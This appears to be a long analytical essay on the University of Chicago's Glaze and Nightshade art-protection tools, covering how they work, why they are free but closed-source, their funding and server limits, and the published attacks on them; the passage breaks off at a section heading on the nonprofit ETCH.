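# Ben Zhao's commitment to keeping Glaze and Nightshade free and noncommercial

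## What the tools do and what "free" means

Glaze and Nightshade are programs that alter digital artworks so that image generators learn the wrong things from them. The Glaze Project, a University of Chicago research team led by computer science professor Ben Zhao, released Glaze in March 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. In August 2023, it also opened WebGlaze, a web version of Glaze for artists whose own devices cannot run the program. Artists pay nothing for any of the three tools, and Zhao has said that there is no business behind them. The tools are free in some senses of the word but not in others, so the extent of his commitment depends on which sense is meant.

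### The request from artists

An image generator such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion turns a written prompt into a picture. Its developers train it on very large collections of captioned pictures from the web, including much copyrighted art. Anyone with a copy of an open model can train it a little further on one artist's work until it produces new pictures in that artist's style, which is called style mimicry. In *Glaze*, the paper that introduced the program, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found that a mimic needs as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a low-end graphics card.

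Zhao and his wife, Heather Zheng, both professors at the University of Chicago, run the Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data Lab, or SAND Lab. Before it worked on protecting art, the lab built Fawkes, a program that alters photographs of faces to defeat facial recognition. In 2022 Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator, emailed the lab to ask whether Fawkes could also protect her art, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). It could not, and the question puzzled the lab. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* describes a talk in which Zhao recalled the reaction as "Why does art need protection?"

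Van Deun told the lab about an upcoming online town hall held by the Concept Art Association, an artists' organisation. Shan and colleagues date the meeting to November 2022 in the slides of their conference talk. At the meeting, Zhao offered several kinds of help, including a tool that would track how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist would know how much profit could come back to them. Karla Ortiz, the artist who hosted the meeting, instead wanted a tool that would make a model produce bananas whenever someone typed Ortiz's name into a prompt.

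The lab built Glaze, a program that spoils AI mimicry of artists' work. A tracking tool would presumably have needed AI companies to agree to pay and someone to collect the money, while Glaze only needs to reach artists. The team began work in December 2022 and released it publicly three months later.

### How Glaze and Nightshade work

An image model converts each picture into a long list of numbers, called features, which together record its subject, colour, shape and style. Glaze changes a picture so that its features indicate a different style, while a person sees almost the same picture.

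It begins by choosing a false style to aim at. The program measures how far the artist's work lies, in features, from a public collection of other artists' styles. It keeps the styles whose distance falls between the 50th and 75th percentile and picks one of them at random. A style too close to the artist's own would protect weakly and one too far away would leave visible noise, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025). Glaze then makes a private copy of the picture, repainted by an AI model in the chosen style. Last, it searches for a small change, δ, to the original:

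minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the original picture, T the false style, Ω(x, T) the repainted copy and Φ the part of the model that extracts features. The search brings the altered picture's features as close as possible to the copy's while keeping |δ|, a measure of how noticeable the change is, below the limit p. Because the original and the copy show the same scene, the change affects style much more than subject. Training a model on pictures altered this way teaches it to associate the wrong style with the artist's name.

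In the team's own tests, with 1,156 participants from the artist community, more than 93% of the artists rated the protection successful, and more than 92% would have posted the altered pictures on their own websites. Later attacks have weakened the first result.

Nightshade targets a picture's content. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but to a model its features match a cat's, and a model that trains on enough such pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. A single artist can get some benefit from Glaze, but Nightshade needs many altered pictures to have an effect, and it damages the model as a whole. Its developers told users that they meant to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data, not to break models, MediaNama (2024) reported. On Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast, Zhao said the program was meant to "give a little bit of teeth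 to copyright".

University of Chicago Magazine reported almost seven million downloads of Glaze, and Chicago magazine reported more than two million downloads of Nightshade in March 2025.

### The commitment and four senses of "free"

The fullest statement of the commitment is on the Glaze Project's "What is Glaze" page. Zhao writes there that he and, he thinks, the team are not interested in profit. "There is no business model, no subscription, no hidden ..." he writes.

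Two of those denials, the subscription and the hidden fees, concern what an artist might have to pay. The other two concern how the team organises itself, and they go further, since a company can charge artists nothing and still aim to profit from someone else. All four are in the present tense, and Zhao does not say how long the arrangement will last or that the project will never take income from any source. The same passage also rules out collecting users' data, a common way to fund free software. Glaze runs on the artist's own computer, sends no art back to the team, and contacts the project's servers only to check for updates.

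According to the next sentence on the page, Glaze is free for anyone to use but is not open source. Readers easily confuse the two. Tom's Hardware's *Glaze 1.0 Modifies Art to Block AI-Generated Imitations* called the program an "open-source tool", though by the project's own account it has never been one. "Free" can mean at least four different things: that the user pays nothing, that the makers have no commercial purpose, that outsiders may read and reuse the code, and that anyone may use the tool.

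| | No price | No commercial purpose | Open code | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Yes | Yes, by Zhao's statement | No | Yes |
| Nightshade | Yes | Yes, if Zhao's statement about the team extends to it | No, ready-built programs only | Yes, on accepting the licence |
| WebGlaze | Yes | Yes, research grants pay for it | No, it runs on servers the project rents | No, by invitation |

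The second column describes the makers, not the users. Most of the artists who use Glaze are trying to earn a living, and Zhao meant Nightshade for companies as well as individuals who want to keep their work out of training data. So the project can have commercial users and still be noncommercial.

The difference between Glaze and WebGlaze in the last column matters more in practice than it appears to. Glaze is unrestricted, but artists with a Mac, an older PC, a phone or an unsupported make of graphics card cannot easily run it, so the project directs them to WebGlaze. The project gives out free WebGlaze invitations to human artists, on the condition that they do not use generative AI tools.

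### The licences

Users agree to the project's software licence by downloading Nightshade, according to the Nightshade team's *Download Nightshade* (2024). The team also points to non-commercial licences for software packages it built into the program, and says it used a commercial licence for PyQt, a toolkit for making windows and buttons.

The non-commercial licences on Nightshade's components also bind its makers, so the team could probably not sell the program as it stands without replacing those packages or getting new permission from their owners. PyQt's developer offers it under two licences. One requires anyone who distributes a program built on PyQt to publish that program's code, and the other, which is paid, does not. The team took the paid licence, which lets it give the program away without publishing the code.

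The download page has no rule on whether artists may sell protected pictures, but the purpose of the tools strongly suggests that they may. Shan and colleagues designed Glaze for people who post samples of their work to win commissions and sell art, and a ban on selling the treated pictures would make it useless to them. That purpose doesn't grant any rights, though, so an artist with a large contract at stake should go by the wording of the licence, and of the package licences if they limit commercial use.

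### Why the code is closed

The Glaze Project's stated reason for withholding the code is "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", which are attacks designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. An attacker with the code could read the exact settings, run the program thousands of times under controlled conditions, and adjust a removal method until it worked.

Security researchers have long distrusted this kind of reasoning. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, collect the modern arguments against secrecy. Designers cannot build a system without flaws, so the best hope is that many people look for the flaws and report them. Secrecy keeps honest researchers away, leaves users unable to judge their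 own risk, and lets the owner put off repairs. Park and Park grant that the opposing view has some merit, since publishing a flaw can help attackers. The field's position is that the benefits of openness outweigh that risk, though they note that this position has rested more on experience than on proof.

They prove one part of it. In their model, hackers choose which systems to examine. Some would report a flaw and others would exploit it, and the exploiters tend to gain more from finding one. A closed system takes more effort to examine than an open one, so only hackers who expect a large reward will examine it, and those hackers are disproportionately exploiters. With enough hackers, an exploiter is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

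The result seems to apply only partly to Glaze. It requires exploiters to have more to gain than honest researchers, which is plausible for flaws in banking software. A forger who strips Glaze from a portfolio gets the style of one artist, whose commissions are often modest, while an academic who breaks Glaze gets a publication. The two attacks that the Glaze Project lists on its site both came from researchers who shared their findings with the team, as one would expect if honest researchers had the stronger motive. This is weak evidence, because forgers who succeed have no reason to announce it. A large AI company might gain much more than a lone forger, and it would have little trouble working without the code.

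The model also assumes that a reported flaw gets repaired. A new version of Glaze protects the pictures that artists run through it from then on, but it does nothing for copies already downloaded. That lowers the value of openness and secrecy equally, because a friendly report comes too late for those copies and a secret would have to last for as long as anyone might want to imitate the artist.

Glaze is only partly closed. Shan and colleagues published the method, including the formula above, but the team withholds the implementation and whatever it has changed in later versions. The researchers tested Glaze against a mimic who knew both the algorithm and the feature extractor. The mimic tried adding noise, compressing the pictures, cleaning up the results and training the model to resist the alterations, but artists still rated the protection successful more than 85% of the time. If those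 figures had held, Glaze would have come close to meeting Kerckhoffs's standard, and the closed code would have been an extra precaution.

Keeping the code closed has slowed outsiders without stopping them. For *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) had to test the released Windows program without seeing its code, because Glaze has no public codebase and the Glaze team was unable to share one. The University of Cambridge reported that researchers there and elsewhere later learned to recognise and remove Nightshade's changes from protected pictures that were already public. Because the tools are free, anyone can download them, run pictures through them and compare the results with the originals, even without access to the code.

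The team has not directly answered the argument from Kerckhoffs. Its nearest reply came in a note on the work of Hönig and colleagues, where the Glaze Project disputed the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none. The team wrote that security is "an ongoing battle" and that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are all useful though none is proof against future attacks. This is a fair defence of releasing Glaze at all, but it does not show that Glaze is safer with its code closed, because the analogy fits an open-source virus scanner equally well.

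Another drawback of closed code is that outsiders cannot maintain the program. When Nvidia released its 50-series graphics cards, Glaze needed a new version, 2.2, to support them, according to the Glaze Project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*. If the code were open, any programmer among the artists' supporters could have made that change. Only the team can do so now, so artists who rely on the free tool depend on the team to keep updating it.

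## Why Zhao says artists should not pay

Zhao has given his reasons for not charging artists in interviews and project pages over three years, usually while explaining something else. Together they make a fairly good case, but he leaves some steps of the argument unstated.

### What Zhao has said about money

When Glaze came out in March 2023, Zhao talked to TechCrunch about artists' need for help but did not discuss price. He said independent artists no longer felt able to post and advertise their work for commissions, "and that's really their livelihood". He hoped other researchers would also build tools for people who "lack champions in a technology setting".

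Zhao spoke about income more directly in the August 2024 episode of Big Brains. In the University of Chicago transcript, he says art is "already not exactly a wealthy profession" and that many artists put up with low pay because they love the work. His example was Kelly McKernan, an independent artist who had become well known and financially comfortable after decades of practice. McKernan then discovered that a large AI training set included the artist's work and that people were using the artist's name as a Midjourney prompt. Zhao said that within about a year, McKernan was struggling to pay the rent.

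The Glaze Project makes the same point on its main page, which says most artists "generally barely make a living". It gives this as a reason for building Glaze and only implies that it is also a reason not to charge. Zhao comes closer to explaining why the tools are free when he says the team's goals are to learn new things through research and do some good in the world with them. His statement that there is no business model follows directly from those goals.

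Zhao spoke most explicitly about profit in April 2026, when he had just launched ETCH (Ethical Technology and Computing for Humanity). He told the newsletter writer Graham Lovelace (2026), in *Creators' hero unveils ethical tech venture in fight to preserve human creativity*, that making the organisation a nonprofit was "an easy call". He said that a "desperate race to maximise profit" drives much of the harm and hype around AI, and that he and his colleagues had set out to do the opposite when they started Glaze. They wanted to protect human creativity, "not profit from its adversity". A month earlier, in *Meet the computer scientist seeking to save human creativity*, he had told Lovelace that he helps artists out of "basic human empathy".

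The Glaze Project also writes that WebGlaze "will always remain free to artists", and Zhao told Lovelace that the team's tools would always be free for "individual creatives". Heather Zheng was a little more guarded on Big Brains. The transcript is awkward at this point, but she seems to say that the team does not claim it will never take any money, only that it makes the program free for artists.

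Zhao says explicitly that artists earn little, that the pursuit of profit causes much of the harm, and that the researchers want knowledge and public benefit. He does not say in these statements that people should not have to pay for protection against harm that others cause. After interviewing him, Dang wrote about kindness and fairness in *Protecting Artists from AI*, but those are Dang's words. Zhao's remark about adversity comes closest to the fairness argument, though it is more about what the researchers should refuse to earn than what artists should refuse to pay.

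### Could artists afford a fee?

*The “poison pill” that protects artists’ work from AI scraping* (Leeson and Ryssdal, 2024), a report for the American radio programme Marketplace, cites an estimate from the online magazine Contemporary Art Issue that 85% of visual artists make less than $25,000 a year. Leeson and Ryssdal do not say whether this covers only earnings from art or includes other jobs. The difference matters a good deal, because an illustrator who makes $5,000 from commissions and also teaches full time is better off than one who lives on the $5,000 alone.

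If Glaze cost $10 a month, a hypothetical price in the range of an ordinary software subscription, an artist would pay $120 a year. That is about 0.5% of a $25,000 income, 1.2% of $10,000 and 2.4% of $5,000. The fee would be a real burden at $5,000, but most artists with incomes close to $25,000 could probably afford it if they thought Glaze was worth it. Low income alone therefore doesn't show that Glaze should be free, because it would equally support a discount or a fee charged only above a certain income.

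A better argument from money, which Zhao does not make, is that many artists who could afford the fee would still be sensible to refuse it. An artist might have a 2% chance of attracting a mimic in a given year and lose $5,000 in commissions if it happened. If Glaze would prevent half the loss, it is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50 a year to that artist, well under the $120 fee. It is worth $500 a year to a famous artist with a 20% chance of attracting a mimic and the same possible loss. These numbers are also invented, but the pattern would hold for many others. A fee would mainly drive away lesser-known artists, who make up most of the profession.

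For artists whose devices cannot run Glaze, equipment is a larger expense than any likely subscription. A $300 graphics card would cost as much as two and a half years of the hypothetical subscription. WebGlaze may therefore help an artist with little money more than the free desktop program does, because it also provides the computing power.

### Who should bear the cost

If most artists could afford a small fee, the case against charging one has to rest largely on fairness. The obvious argument is that artists should not have to pay to prevent harm that AI developers and mimics cause.

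As a general rule, the fairness argument would also mean that locksmiths and antivirus companies should not charge. People buy locks because of burglars and virus scanners because of criminals who write viruses, and the Glaze team has compared Glaze to a virus scanner. Few would say that a locksmith wrongs the customer by charging, so the argument works only if something sets artists apart from people who buy locks.

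One possible reason is that artists have already contributed without payment. Image generators depend on their work and, according to Zhao, can then reduce their income by producing substitutes. Burglars, by contrast, don't usually use what they steal to compete with their victims. A subscription to Glaze would charge artists who have already supplied their work for free and lost business to the generators.

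Zhao's phrase about adversity suggests another argument. A company that sold Glaze by subscription would earn more as artists became more afraid of AI, and it would lose its customers if legislators solved the problem. Zhao and Zheng both said on Big Brains that they hoped new legal protections would make Glaze and Nightshade unnecessary, and Zheng called being able to say so in two or three years "my dream answer". Their team has no sales to lose if that happens. Locksmiths also profit from the threat they protect people against, and society tolerates it, so this conflict of interest is a reason to prefer a noncommercial tool but doesn't prove that selling one is wrong. It is still a better argument than the claim that the race for profit caused the harm, since one company's greed doesn't make it unfair for another to charge.

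Zhao also does not treat nonprofit status as a guarantee of good conduct. In the TechCrunch interview, he said that some developers of image generators had used a nonprofit as a proxy to prey on copyrighted work. He objects to profiting from artists' work or distress, which an organisation of any legal form can do.

Fairness to artists also does not explain why Zhao promises free tools to individual creatives but is open to charging companies. On Big Brains, he named film and game studios among the creators with "absolutely no protection" against AI training. If being harmed were enough to excuse someone from paying, a studio whose pictures were used to train a model would be excused too. Ability to pay therefore seems to matter to Zhao after all, probably along with the weak position of a person working alone.

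### Nightshade needs many users

Nightshade provides a practical reason not to charge. DailyAI quoted its developers as hoping that the extra training costs would make licensing pictures from their creators "a viable alternative". Zhao told Leeson and Ryssdal in February 2024 that he wanted companies to "actually start thinking about licensing content from artists".

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single picture. A company can license it for a price L, or take it from the web and pay c to check it for poison. There is also some chance, q, that the picture is poisoned and gets past the check, in which case it does damage worth D to the model. Licensing is cheaper when

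L < c + qD

CDO Magazine (2024) described Nightshade as putting a small incremental price on data that companies scrape without permission. The right-hand side of the formula is that price. If a licence costs $1 and a check costs one cent, the expected damage has to make up the other 99 cents, so a small price may well not be enough. Wide use raises that price by increasing both q, because more of the pictures on the web are poisoned, and D, because poisoned pictures of the same subject reinforce one another. The World Economic Forum's *What is Nightshade* (2023), citing MIT Technology Review, says more use of the tool could mean more poisoning.

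Estimates of how many treated images Nightshade needs depend on how much of a model it is meant to damage. Zhao said on Big Brains that 100 or 200 treated pictures of cows could be enough to make a model draw cars instead, which is damage to one subject. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* puts the requirement for disrupting a whole model in the millions and concludes that an artist who uses Nightshade alone will see no benefit. Both numbers could be right. If a model knows 10,000 common subjects and each takes 200 pictures to corrupt, the total is two million. The real number might be lower, since damage spreads between related subjects. Document Journal's *The tool sabotages machine learning models from the inside* (2023) gives the example of a few dozen poisoned pictures of dragons affecting "fantasy art" in general.

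Companies could also respond to Nightshade without licensing art. Zhao told Document Journal that many would try countermeasures, and that some might slow development or use only images without Nightshade. "There's a lot of risk for these companies, and that's by design," he said. If a company avoids treated images, it leaves their creators alone but doesn't pay them. Some artists would be content with that, but it falls short of the stated goal.

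On Big Brains, Zhao said that AI companies were coercing smaller websites into licensing deals, since a site could either accept a small fee or have its content taken for nothing. He hoped that poisoned data would make scraped pictures unreliable, so that companies would need clean ones and owners could ask for more money. Nightshade could therefore help an artist who never corrupts a model, provided that companies believe enough other people are using it.

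Zhao has compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. If enough people do this and the thief can't tell which lunches have hot sauce, the untreated lunches are safer too, so each person has a reason to let the others buy it. Similarly, an artist who paid for Nightshade would bear the whole fee but receive a tiny share of the benefit, so even a one-dollar fee could put off many users. Without a fee, some artists use it despite that small share. Kim Van Deun, the illustrator whose email brought the lab into contact with artists, told Chicago magazine that she prefers Nightshade for the work she posts because she expects it to have more impact than Glaze.

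The argument is weaker for Glaze, whose users protect their own style whether or not anyone else uses it, but it still has some force. Zhao told TechCrunch that he wanted to make mimicry so hard that would-be mimics "will just find it easier to go do something else". If they copy an artist who does not use Glaze instead, then charging for the program would push them towards artists who could not pay or had decided not to.

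Zhao does not connect free distribution with wide use in any of these interviews. He comes close on Big Brains, where he says that leaving individual artists to protect themselves would not be enough, because most will never hear of the tool, won't know how to use it or lack the computing power. He does not list price as an obstacle, presumably because the tools are free. In October 2023 MIT Technology Review reported that the team planned to spread Nightshade by making it open source so that others could build their own versions, but the team released it without the code. Zheng says on Big Brains that the team made Glaze free so that artists could actually use it, and in a separate answer that Nightshade has to work at scale. It is reasonable to connect the two statements, but neither she nor Zhao does so.

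### What a free tool still costs

The tools take time to use. At $15 an hour, an artist who spends 40 minutes a month treating pictures gives up $10 worth of work, as much as the imaginary subscription. Many artists also waited weeks or even months for an invitation to WebGlaze in the summer of 2024, according to Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what's next*. The team, mostly volunteers, received hundreds of requests a day as direct messages on social media and checked that each came from a human artist. Anyone who sent a follow-up message went to the back of the queue. Zhao said the team probably couldn't keep up even if it did nothing else.

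A fee would have shortened that queue, partly by paying for staff and partly by turning people away. The Glaze Project writes that because WebGlaze will stay free, it does not plan to open accounts to the general public. Users also have daily and weekly limits. The project has in effect chosen to ration its servers by waiting and vetting instead of by price. That is better for artists with low incomes, but it is hard on anyone who needs to publish a portfolio soon and has no computer that can run the desktop program.

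Both tools also reduce image quality, and the Glaze Project and MediaNama note that the marks are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Zhao told TechCrunch that the protection can also be weaker on something like an architectural sketch, which has little besides white space and black lines in which to hide a change. An artist who works in a clean, minimal style may therefore get more visible marks and less protection than an oil painter.

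The team replies that artists know about the visible noise and accept it. Shawn Shan, the doctoral student who coded the Glaze algorithm, said in a University of Chicago announcement that "quite a few" of the artists they asked were comfortable with the strongest setting. Most of those the team talked to had already begun taking their art down or posting only low-resolution copies, which loses them jobs. Some visible noise is a small drawback by comparison. But the artists accepted the noise in return for protection, so it is worthwhile only to the extent that the protection works.

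Brown Political Review argues that artists treat Glaze and Nightshade as permanent protection when they are the latest round in a contest between computer scientists, and that people who would have kept their work offline may now post it. It names McKernan among the artists who cited the tools as a reason for uploading work again. Zhao wanted artists to return. He told TechCrunch that if artists could feel safer, and mimicry became much harder, the team had "really accomplished our goal". The danger is that artists will go on feeling safe after mimicry becomes easier again.

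The developers are open about the tools' limits. The Glaze Project calls Glaze "not a permanent solution" and a first step while legal and regulatory efforts catch up. In ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, the team similarly described the tools as a safeguard where regulation is lacking, not a complete answer. A noncommercial team also has less reason than a seller to exaggerate what its product can do. But people tend to look harder at things they pay for, and a free download can spread by recommendation among artists who never read the warnings.

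The harm from false confidence depends on what the artist would have done without Glaze. An artist who was going to post the pictures anyway loses a little time and image quality if Glaze fails. But one who posts only because of Glaze may lose control of a whole portfolio, and taking the pictures down won't restore that control once other people have copies.

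## Who pays for the tools and what limits them

U.S. federal grants to the lab paid for part of the research behind Glaze and Nightshade. The University of Chicago provides a server, and students and volunteers do much of the work. This support doesn't automatically grow when more artists want the tools, so the team has to ration anything that costs it more with each new user.

### Research grants and unpaid help

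Shan and colleagues acknowledge the same three sources of support in the Glaze and Nightshade papers. Two are grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds academic research, numbered CNS-2241303 and CNS-1949650. The third is Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aims to make AI systems harder to fool. Glaze and Nightshade fool AI systems, but helping to pay for them is consistent with that aim, since researchers learn to defend a system partly by studying how to attack it.

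The team does not give the size of any of these grants. At least one, NSF grant CNS-1949650, funded research on the security of neural networks that began before Glaze and that the art tools grew out of. Zhao, Lopes and Zheng (2022) presented the project at a meeting of NSF grant holders about six months before the team started on Glaze. Their poster, *Hidden Rules in Neural Networks as Attacks and Adversarial Defenses*, lists papers on backdoors in AI models, attack detection, fake speech, and Fawkes, the lab's earlier tool against facial recognition.

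An NSF grant makes it easy to give a program away, because NSF does not expect a return. But the grant pays for new research over a fixed period, and artists need someone to keep the finished program working after the grant ends.

Zhao's lab has no more than a dozen doctoral students and perhaps a handful of undergraduates and high school researchers, according to Chicago magazine. They also work on other projects, including a program against AI-generated scam websites, which Zhao mentioned in a talk covered by University of Chicago Magazine.

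Stanley Wu, a student jointly advised by Zhao and Zheng, won an NSF fellowship that pays $37,000 a year for three years, according to the University of Chicago's *Two UChicago CS Students Awarded NSF Graduate Research Fellowship*. That figure gives an idea of what a student's time costs. The fellowship supports Wu and is not a budget for Glaze, but it means the lab does not have to pay that stipend from its own grants for those three years.

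Artists have also done work that a company would have had to pay for. Shan and colleagues write that artists helped design Glaze's interface, made instructional videos and ran advertising campaigns on Instagram. The Glaze Project thanks Mayumi Nakamura Birt on its home page for translating the website into Japanese.

The same home page has links for downloads, comments, bug reports and a mailing list, but none for donations, and the project's main pages state no policy on accepting them. Donations might not bring in much anyway. If a million people used the tools and one in a thousand gave $20 a year (these figures are invented), the project would receive $20,000 a year, a little over half of one student's stipend.

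### Where WebGlaze runs

The Glaze Project has published two accounts of the servers behind WebGlaze. In one, the team says it pays for servers in Amazon's cloud with money from research grants. In the other, *WebGlaze*, it says it runs the service on a graphics server in the basement of its own building. The team "used to use Amazon AWS" because it had leftover free credits, which expired after a year.

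WebGlaze now runs on the basement server, since the team describes its use of Amazon in the past tense. It no longer depends on rented machines or on a grant to pay for them. The move probably came in the second half of 2024. WebGlaze opened in August 2023, so a year of credits starting then would have lasted until August 2024. The page that describes the use of Amazon also mentions an attack published in June 2024, so the team was still editing it after that.

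It is less clear who paid Amazon, because the team does not explain how the free credits relate to the research grants. The credits may have come with a grant, or grants may have covered what the credits did not.

The team puts "free" in quotation marks when describing the cost of the basement server. Someone had to buy the machine, and the university presumably pays for its electricity and space. The server also can't run students' experiments while it is processing artists' pictures. The arrangement costs the project no cash, but it will last only until the server fails or the university has a more pressing use for it.

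### What each picture costs

The desktop program avoids nearly all of this expense because it runs on the artist's computer. Once the team has written a version, each extra user adds only the cost of sending the files and answering an occasional check for updates. If Glaze takes five minutes per picture on a graphics card that draws 300 watts, and electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the artist pays less than half a cent for the electricity to treat one picture.

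This allowed a small lab to distribute Glaze widely. Shan and colleagues counted more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023. Zhao said in his University of Chicago talk that Glaze had reached five million downloads in 21 months, which would be around December 2024. The later total is almost seven million.

Those figures are download counts, which can include the same person more than once. An artist who installed versions 1.0, 1.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 may be counted five times, as may someone who tried the program once on each of five computers. If every user had downloaded it five times, seven million downloads would mean 1.4 million people. The total also leaves out artists who have only used WebGlaze. Based on the two dated counts, Glaze gained roughly 240,000 downloads a month between June 2023 and December 2024, about the same pace as in its first three months. New artists may have kept arriving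 at that rate, or existing users may have been downloading updates.

WebGlaze is different because every picture takes time on the team's own hardware. Suppose 10,000 artists each submit five pictures a week and each picture takes five minutes. None of these figures comes from the project.

10,000 × 5 × 5 minutes = 250,000 minutes ≈ 4,170 hours a week

A week has 168 hours, so this would keep about 25 graphics cards running day and night. Power would cost nearly $10,000 a year at the electricity price above. Renting the cards instead, at an assumed $1 an hour each, would cost about $217,000 a year. That difference makes an existing university server very important to a service with no income.

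One server would fill up quickly. Assuming it had eight graphics cards and never stopped, it could treat about 16,100 pictures a week, enough for about 3,200 artists at five pictures each. Demand is also uneven, so a server that can handle an average week could still fall far behind in a busy one.

### Invitations, quotas and a paid alternative

WebGlaze is free, so the team limits its use through invitations and quotas. The Glaze Project says it will probably raise the quotas as it adds servers.

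The team saves computing time in smaller ways too. Users of the desktop program can choose how long Glaze spends on a picture, but WebGlaze uses the medium setting for everyone. The project also asks artists to keep using the desktop program if it works well for them, partly to reduce the load on WebGlaze for others.

Zhao linked the long wait for invitations in mid-2024 to Meta's announcement that it would train AI on its users' data, according to The Decoder's *Demand for Glaze's AI art protection soars*. Artists were waiting for accounts, so more graphics cards would not have shortened the wait. If 300 requests arrived in a day and each took three minutes to check by hand, checking them all would take 15 hours, or about two full-time jobs.

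Whether the checks were worth the delay depends on their purpose. According to The Decoder, one purpose was to prevent abuse of the tools, but turning someone away from WebGlaze does little to stop an attacker from getting Glaze, because anyone can download the desktop version. The checks do more to save server time for the artists who need it and to keep out people who make pictures with AI, whom the project does not want to serve. Automatic accounts with a very small quota might have saved server time with less work, although one person could then have opened many accounts.

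Sanative AI offers a similar service and charges some users. It adds visual noise to pictures on its own servers, so customers do not need a graphics card. In *Sanative Anti-AI Watermarking*, the company promises a free tier with no limit on the number of pictures and explains that uploads are queued because each one takes a lot of computing. Paying members skip the queue and can submit higher-resolution pictures.

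A membership of this kind could help the people who don't pay. If a member pays $10 a month and treats 20 pictures, each taking five minutes on hardware that costs $1 an hour, those pictures cost about $1.67. The remaining $8.33 would cover 20 pictures each for five artists on the free tier. If the company spent the money that way, the free queue would get shorter, even though members go ahead of everyone else.

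This is a serious argument against running WebGlaze without any paid tier, and fairness is only a partial reply to it. An artist who waits two months for a free invitation might well prefer a service where better-paid artists' fees had bought more servers. But a paid tier would give the operator a reason to keep the free queue slow, because artists wouldn't pay to skip a short wait. It would also let artists with more money get help first when everyone wants protection at once, as after Meta's announcement. Sanative does not report on its site how many members it has or whether they cover its costs, so its example doesn't show that the model works.

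### Keeping up with attacks

Electricity costs little compared with people. A full server of eight cards running all year would use about $3,150 of power on the assumptions above. If updates to Glaze took half of one student's year, the stipend alone would cost $18,500 at Wu's rate, before tuition, benefits and the professors' time. Renting servers would make computing the larger cost, but as long as the university provides the hardware, maintenance probably costs more.

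Some of that work comes from the team's own mistakes. The first version of WebGlaze automatically checked whether each picture's protection was strong enough. After many tests, apparently in the autumn of 2023, the team realised that the check was unreliable for some styles. It measured whether the false style appeared in a mimic's output, but not how much of the artist's real style remained. Some artists had therefore received weaker protection than the team intended. The team dropped the check and set strengths for each broad category of style instead.

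Outsiders created more work for the Glaze team by trying to defeat the tool. Several groups tried in the three months after its release, and Shan and colleagues found that the two most serious attempts failed. Later in 2023, researchers presented IMPRESS, a method for removing the protection from pictures, at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Glaze team responded by criticizing the researchers' methods, and it has not linked any Glaze update to IMPRESS.

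The Glaze Project took the 2024 attack more seriously. Hönig and colleagues, three of them at ETH Zurich and one at Google DeepMind, found that simple methods could get around Glaze and similar tools. The project confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. Version 2.1 was available for download the day the project published its response, and WebGlaze was due to get the update later that week.

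The team worked fast for a university lab, but version 2.1 did not settle the matter. The team called the changes "short term tweaks" and said it was planning a stronger update. It also argued that the attack often ruined the picture, especially in faces and textured work, making the result less useful to a mimic. That argument became weaker when the researchers behind the attack shared their code, because the team had tested its own version and acknowledged that the original produced better pictures. The team said art with clear colours and smooth surfaces remained more exposed, especially in styles such as anime that image generators already reproduce well.

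In 2025 another group of researchers published LightShed, which, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*, shows that Glaze and Nightshade are "not a reliable means" of keeping pictures out of AI training. On its home page, the Glaze Project presents version 2.1 of Glaze as a response to an attack but describes version 2.2 only as support for new Nvidia graphics cards. Version 2.2 therefore shows that the team was still maintaining Glaze, but it isn't evidence that the team had an answer to LightShed.

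Attackers also have much less work to do than the team and the artists. A researcher has to break Glaze only once, but the team then has to write an update and artists have to treat their pictures again, which the project expects them to do "as needed". A WebGlaze user with 200 pictures online and a hypothetical quota of five a week would need 40 weeks. If 10,000 artists did the same, the eight-card server would need well over two years to process the two million pictures, and another attack could easily appear before it finished.

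Sanative plans to add a personal gallery where users could apply the latest protection to stored pictures with one click. WebGlaze can't offer this now because it deletes the original and the treated copy as soon as it has emailed the result. Artists who distrust companies that collect art will probably welcome the deletion, but they have to upload everything again after each update to get the latest protection. A gallery would not solve the computing problem, since the server would still have to process every picture.

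### If the grants end or the students leave

The team promised in its response to the Zurich attack that "as attacks come, we will be here to analyze them", but its grants run out and its students graduate. Shawn Shan coded the original algorithm as a doctoral student, and whoever takes over such work has to learn the code in detail. The university rewards researchers mainly for new results, and updating the software to support a new graphics card does not lead to a paper.

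Without the team, the desktop version of Glaze would last for a while. It runs offline, so artists' existing copies would keep working even if the project's website disappeared. But without updates, Glaze might not be able to use the graphics card in an artist's new computer, as would have happened with Nvidia's 50-series cards without version 2.2. Each new attack would also weaken Glaze's protection, and nobody would be improving it. WebGlaze would fail sooner because it needs a working server and someone to manage accounts. The artists who rely on it are the least able to switch to the desktop program.

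Because the code is closed, nobody could take over until the team chose a successor or published the code. The team could promise now to publish it if they ever stopped work, which would give artists some insurance. But publication would also help people strip the protection from pictures already online, when no team was left to respond. A successor with its own income would avoid that problem, and the obvious candidate is ETCH, the nonprofit that Zhao and Zheng founded.

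## The nonprofit and the question of licensing to companies

ETCH could in principle support the art tools after the research grants end, but so far it is a small organisation with one product. Zhao would like companies to help pay for its work. Whether that fits his commitment to artists depends mostly on what the companies would get in return and whether the money would go to ETCH.

### ETCH and its first product

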